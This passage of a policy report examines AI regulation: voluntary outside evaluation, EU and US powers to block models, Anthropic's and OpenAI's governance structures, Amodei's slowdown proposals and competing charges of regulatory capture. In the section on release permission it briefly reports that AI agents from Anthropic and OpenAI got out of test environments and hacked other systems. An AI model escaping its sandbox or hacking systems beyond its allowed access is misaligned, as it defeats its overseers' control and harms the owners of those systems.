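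For now, most outside evaluation is voluntary. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work in-house with employee-like access, but Mowshowitz reports that the access has fallen short of the promise, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to get independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, but Meta had not signed by January 2026. Sacks says that METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR takes no fees from developers, but changing who pays evaluators would not remove friendships or shared beliefs in such a small field.

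### Permission to release a model

The 1938 drug law gave Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration the power to keep thalidomide off the American market. People who want a similar agency for AI argue that officials should see evidence of safety before a powerful model reaches the public. By December 2026 governments had some power to stop a model, but no country had copied the drug system in full.

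| Arrangement | Status | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026 | Evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US executive order | Issued in June 2026 | Ask developers for voluntary access up to 30 days before release |
| US export controls | Used against Anthropic in June 2026 | Cut off foreign users |
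| Bipartisan Senate bill | Under negotiation before the November elections | Block unsafe models, with an appeal to the federal courts |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Draft, which Anthropic has promised to revise | Block a model after showing a court that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

The EU's powers, which The Next Web described in August 2026, let the Commission act against a model but do not require every developer to wait for approval. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within weeks, because their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could act over a finished product but not over an accident during its development.

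The American arrangement is harder to describe because much of it is unwritten. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that it amounts to licensing in practice, although the executive order states that it creates no licence. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone until 1 July. The company says it got about 90 minutes' warning and no specific reasons, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Under such a system, developers cannot know what they have to prove, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials stopped a model because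 it was dangerous or for another reason.

Sacks predicts that a formal agency would be worse. He expects Democrats to create one and use it to control what AI models may say about politics. This is a fair worry about any power to block a product that people use to get information, and drug regulators never faced it. But the government he had advised took two models offline with hardly any notice. A published standard and a right of appeal would limit officials of either party.

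Sacks's other objection is delay. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that he calls the idea a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and says drug and aircraft approvals take years. A drug company's own trials take up most of those years, since the FDA's deadlines for its review are measured in months. But six months is a long time for a product that its maker replaces within a year. Peltzman's finding that America got fewer new drugs after 1962 is the best historical support for this concern.

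An AI agency would also find it harder than a drug regulator does to say what it was approving. A drug company names the illness its product treats, and trials can show whether it works, but a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses. Testing for a few specific dangers is more practical. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wants compulsory tests for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research.

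A deadline can weaken pre-release review. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a framework in which a federal testing centre would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The 1938 drug law also let a drug go on sale if the FDA did not act in time, but the FDA could refuse it before then. An understaffed agency with no veto could do little to stop models from going on sale.

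### Can a company bind itself?

Some founders have tried to restrain themselves before any law does. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a trust with no financial stake in it elects some of its directors. A non-profit has controlled OpenAI in some form since it began. OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation in a reorganisation in October 2025, and the OpenAI Foundation kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, those directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they decide safety questions.

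Many critics expect such arrangements to fail. They argue that only large investors and computing companies can afford to train a frontier model, and that these backers will not keep funding a company that might refuse to sell the result. A developer that held back for long would lose its funding and staff to a rival. On this view, only companies that maximise profit can stay at the frontier, and their unusual structures survive because they have not yet limited profit.

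OpenAI's history gives the argument some support. In November 2023 its non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors left. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not have kept the company together without him.

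A company at the frontier can sometimes be cautious, and the argument goes too far if it denies this. In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, a developer with a lead can give up some of it to be more careful, and Rose found that profitable airlines had fewer accidents. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. But its managers chose the delay themselves, so it does not show that the trust could have forced them to delay. Neither the trust nor OpenAI's foundation is known to have stopped a profitable release.

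In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its stated purpose. Customers and members of the public cannot sue on this ground, even if the company has harmed them.

Strine puts more weight on ordinary management. Senior people at GM and Boeing did not know important facts about the ignition switch and MCAS. Strine would give each board a committee with expertise in the company's main business, because audit committees are chosen for financial skill and already have too much to do. He would have directors see the AI working and keep asking how the company makes money from it. He also wants pay to depend on how employees sell as well as how much they sell. These changes need no new law, but a board that does not want to hear bad news can set up a committee and ignore it.

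### Agreeing to slow down

If rivalry is the problem, a rule that covers every rival should help more than good intentions at one company. The states' settlement with Meta reflects the same reasoning, since it tied part of the payment to what TikTok and YouTube do. In September 2026, Amodei first called for AI developers to "pace the frontier". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists evaluators inside each company, common limits among developers in democratic countries, and then an attempt at a global agreement.

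He added detail on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises his five proposals for a law:

- Developers would assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators would work inside each company.
- A powerful new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before helping to build its successor.
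- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its own new frontier models, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it slows a process in which each model speeds up work on the next. A developer that built two new generations a year and waited 90 days each time could lose up to six months of the newest models' help. The actual delay would be shorter, since older models and human researchers would keep working. But Amodei says America's lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months, so a long wait could use up much of it.

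Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves if they were so worried. He said they were asking the government to suspend competition law so they could "form a cartel". The cigarette companies' pact not to compete on safety supports this objection. An agreement among rivals can protect the public or keep it ignorant, so its terms need to be public and someone other than the companies has to enforce them.

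His advice to go ahead alone is weaker. It assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies at the frontier, but Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and late November. If the two companies slowed down, Google and the leading Chinese developers could pass them.

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei replies that authoritarian countries might then build it first. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone, since his answer would show whether China is his real objection.

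The strongest evidence against Anthropic came from its own lobbying. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. The Next Web reported that month that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. It required no licence for evaluators and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would revise it. Six weeks later Amodei wrote in an essay that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements that states could add to. The essay could be a sincere correction or a response to bad publicity, and the revised bill will be better evidence of Anthropic's position.

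### Who is capturing whom?

People on both sides of this debate accuse their opponents of *regulatory capture*. Birhane and colleagues say AI companies do this by resisting rules, while Sacks says Anthropic does it by asking for them.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* counts 249 examples in 100 news articles, but the total depends heavily on how the articles were chosen and read. The paper took 25 from a private discussion forum where researchers had been sharing news about the subject, and sampled the other 75 from Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum's articles and 3% of those from Reuters. The Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary news coverage, though journalists tend to report influence when it is unusual or controversial.

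Two people read each article separately. At first they identified exactly the same forms of influence in 21 articles, agreed on at least one form in another 44, and agreed on none in 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped examples they could not agree on. This is a reasonable way to develop new categories, but another team might well have reached a different total.

The categories are also broad. One of the most common, disregarding existing laws on matters such as privacy and copyright, appeared in 17% of the articles. This may be serious misconduct, but it differs from controlling the regulator. Hyping AI and playing down its risks both count as influence, so a company could add to the total by doing either. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure the extent of capture or whether any of this conduct changed a law.

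Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes him as writing in September 2026 that if the companies would not slow down without new rules, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". He thinks an expensive approval process would keep out smaller competitors. Federal meat inspection had some of that effect on small meatpackers, though it also protected the public.

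Sacks faces the same accusation. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from a group that tracks corporate influence on government, says that he has extensive investments in AI and steered Trump's policy to the industry's benefit. Having a stake in AI policy doesn't make Sacks wrong about Anthropic or Amodei wrong about the danger.

A rule's details are better evidence of regulatory capture than its supporters' motives. California's heaviest duties apply only to AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so they are a poor way to keep small companies out of the market. A rule that let the largest developers write the tests or choose who ran them would deserve more suspicion.

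Birhane and colleagues recommend measures developed for the tobacco industry, such as binding rules for meetings between officials and companies. Strine would require companies to get approval from a large majority of shareholders before spending on politics, and ban them from giving to partisan committees. He accepts that such limits are hard to achieve in the United States, where the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision removed long-standing restrictions on corporate political spending.
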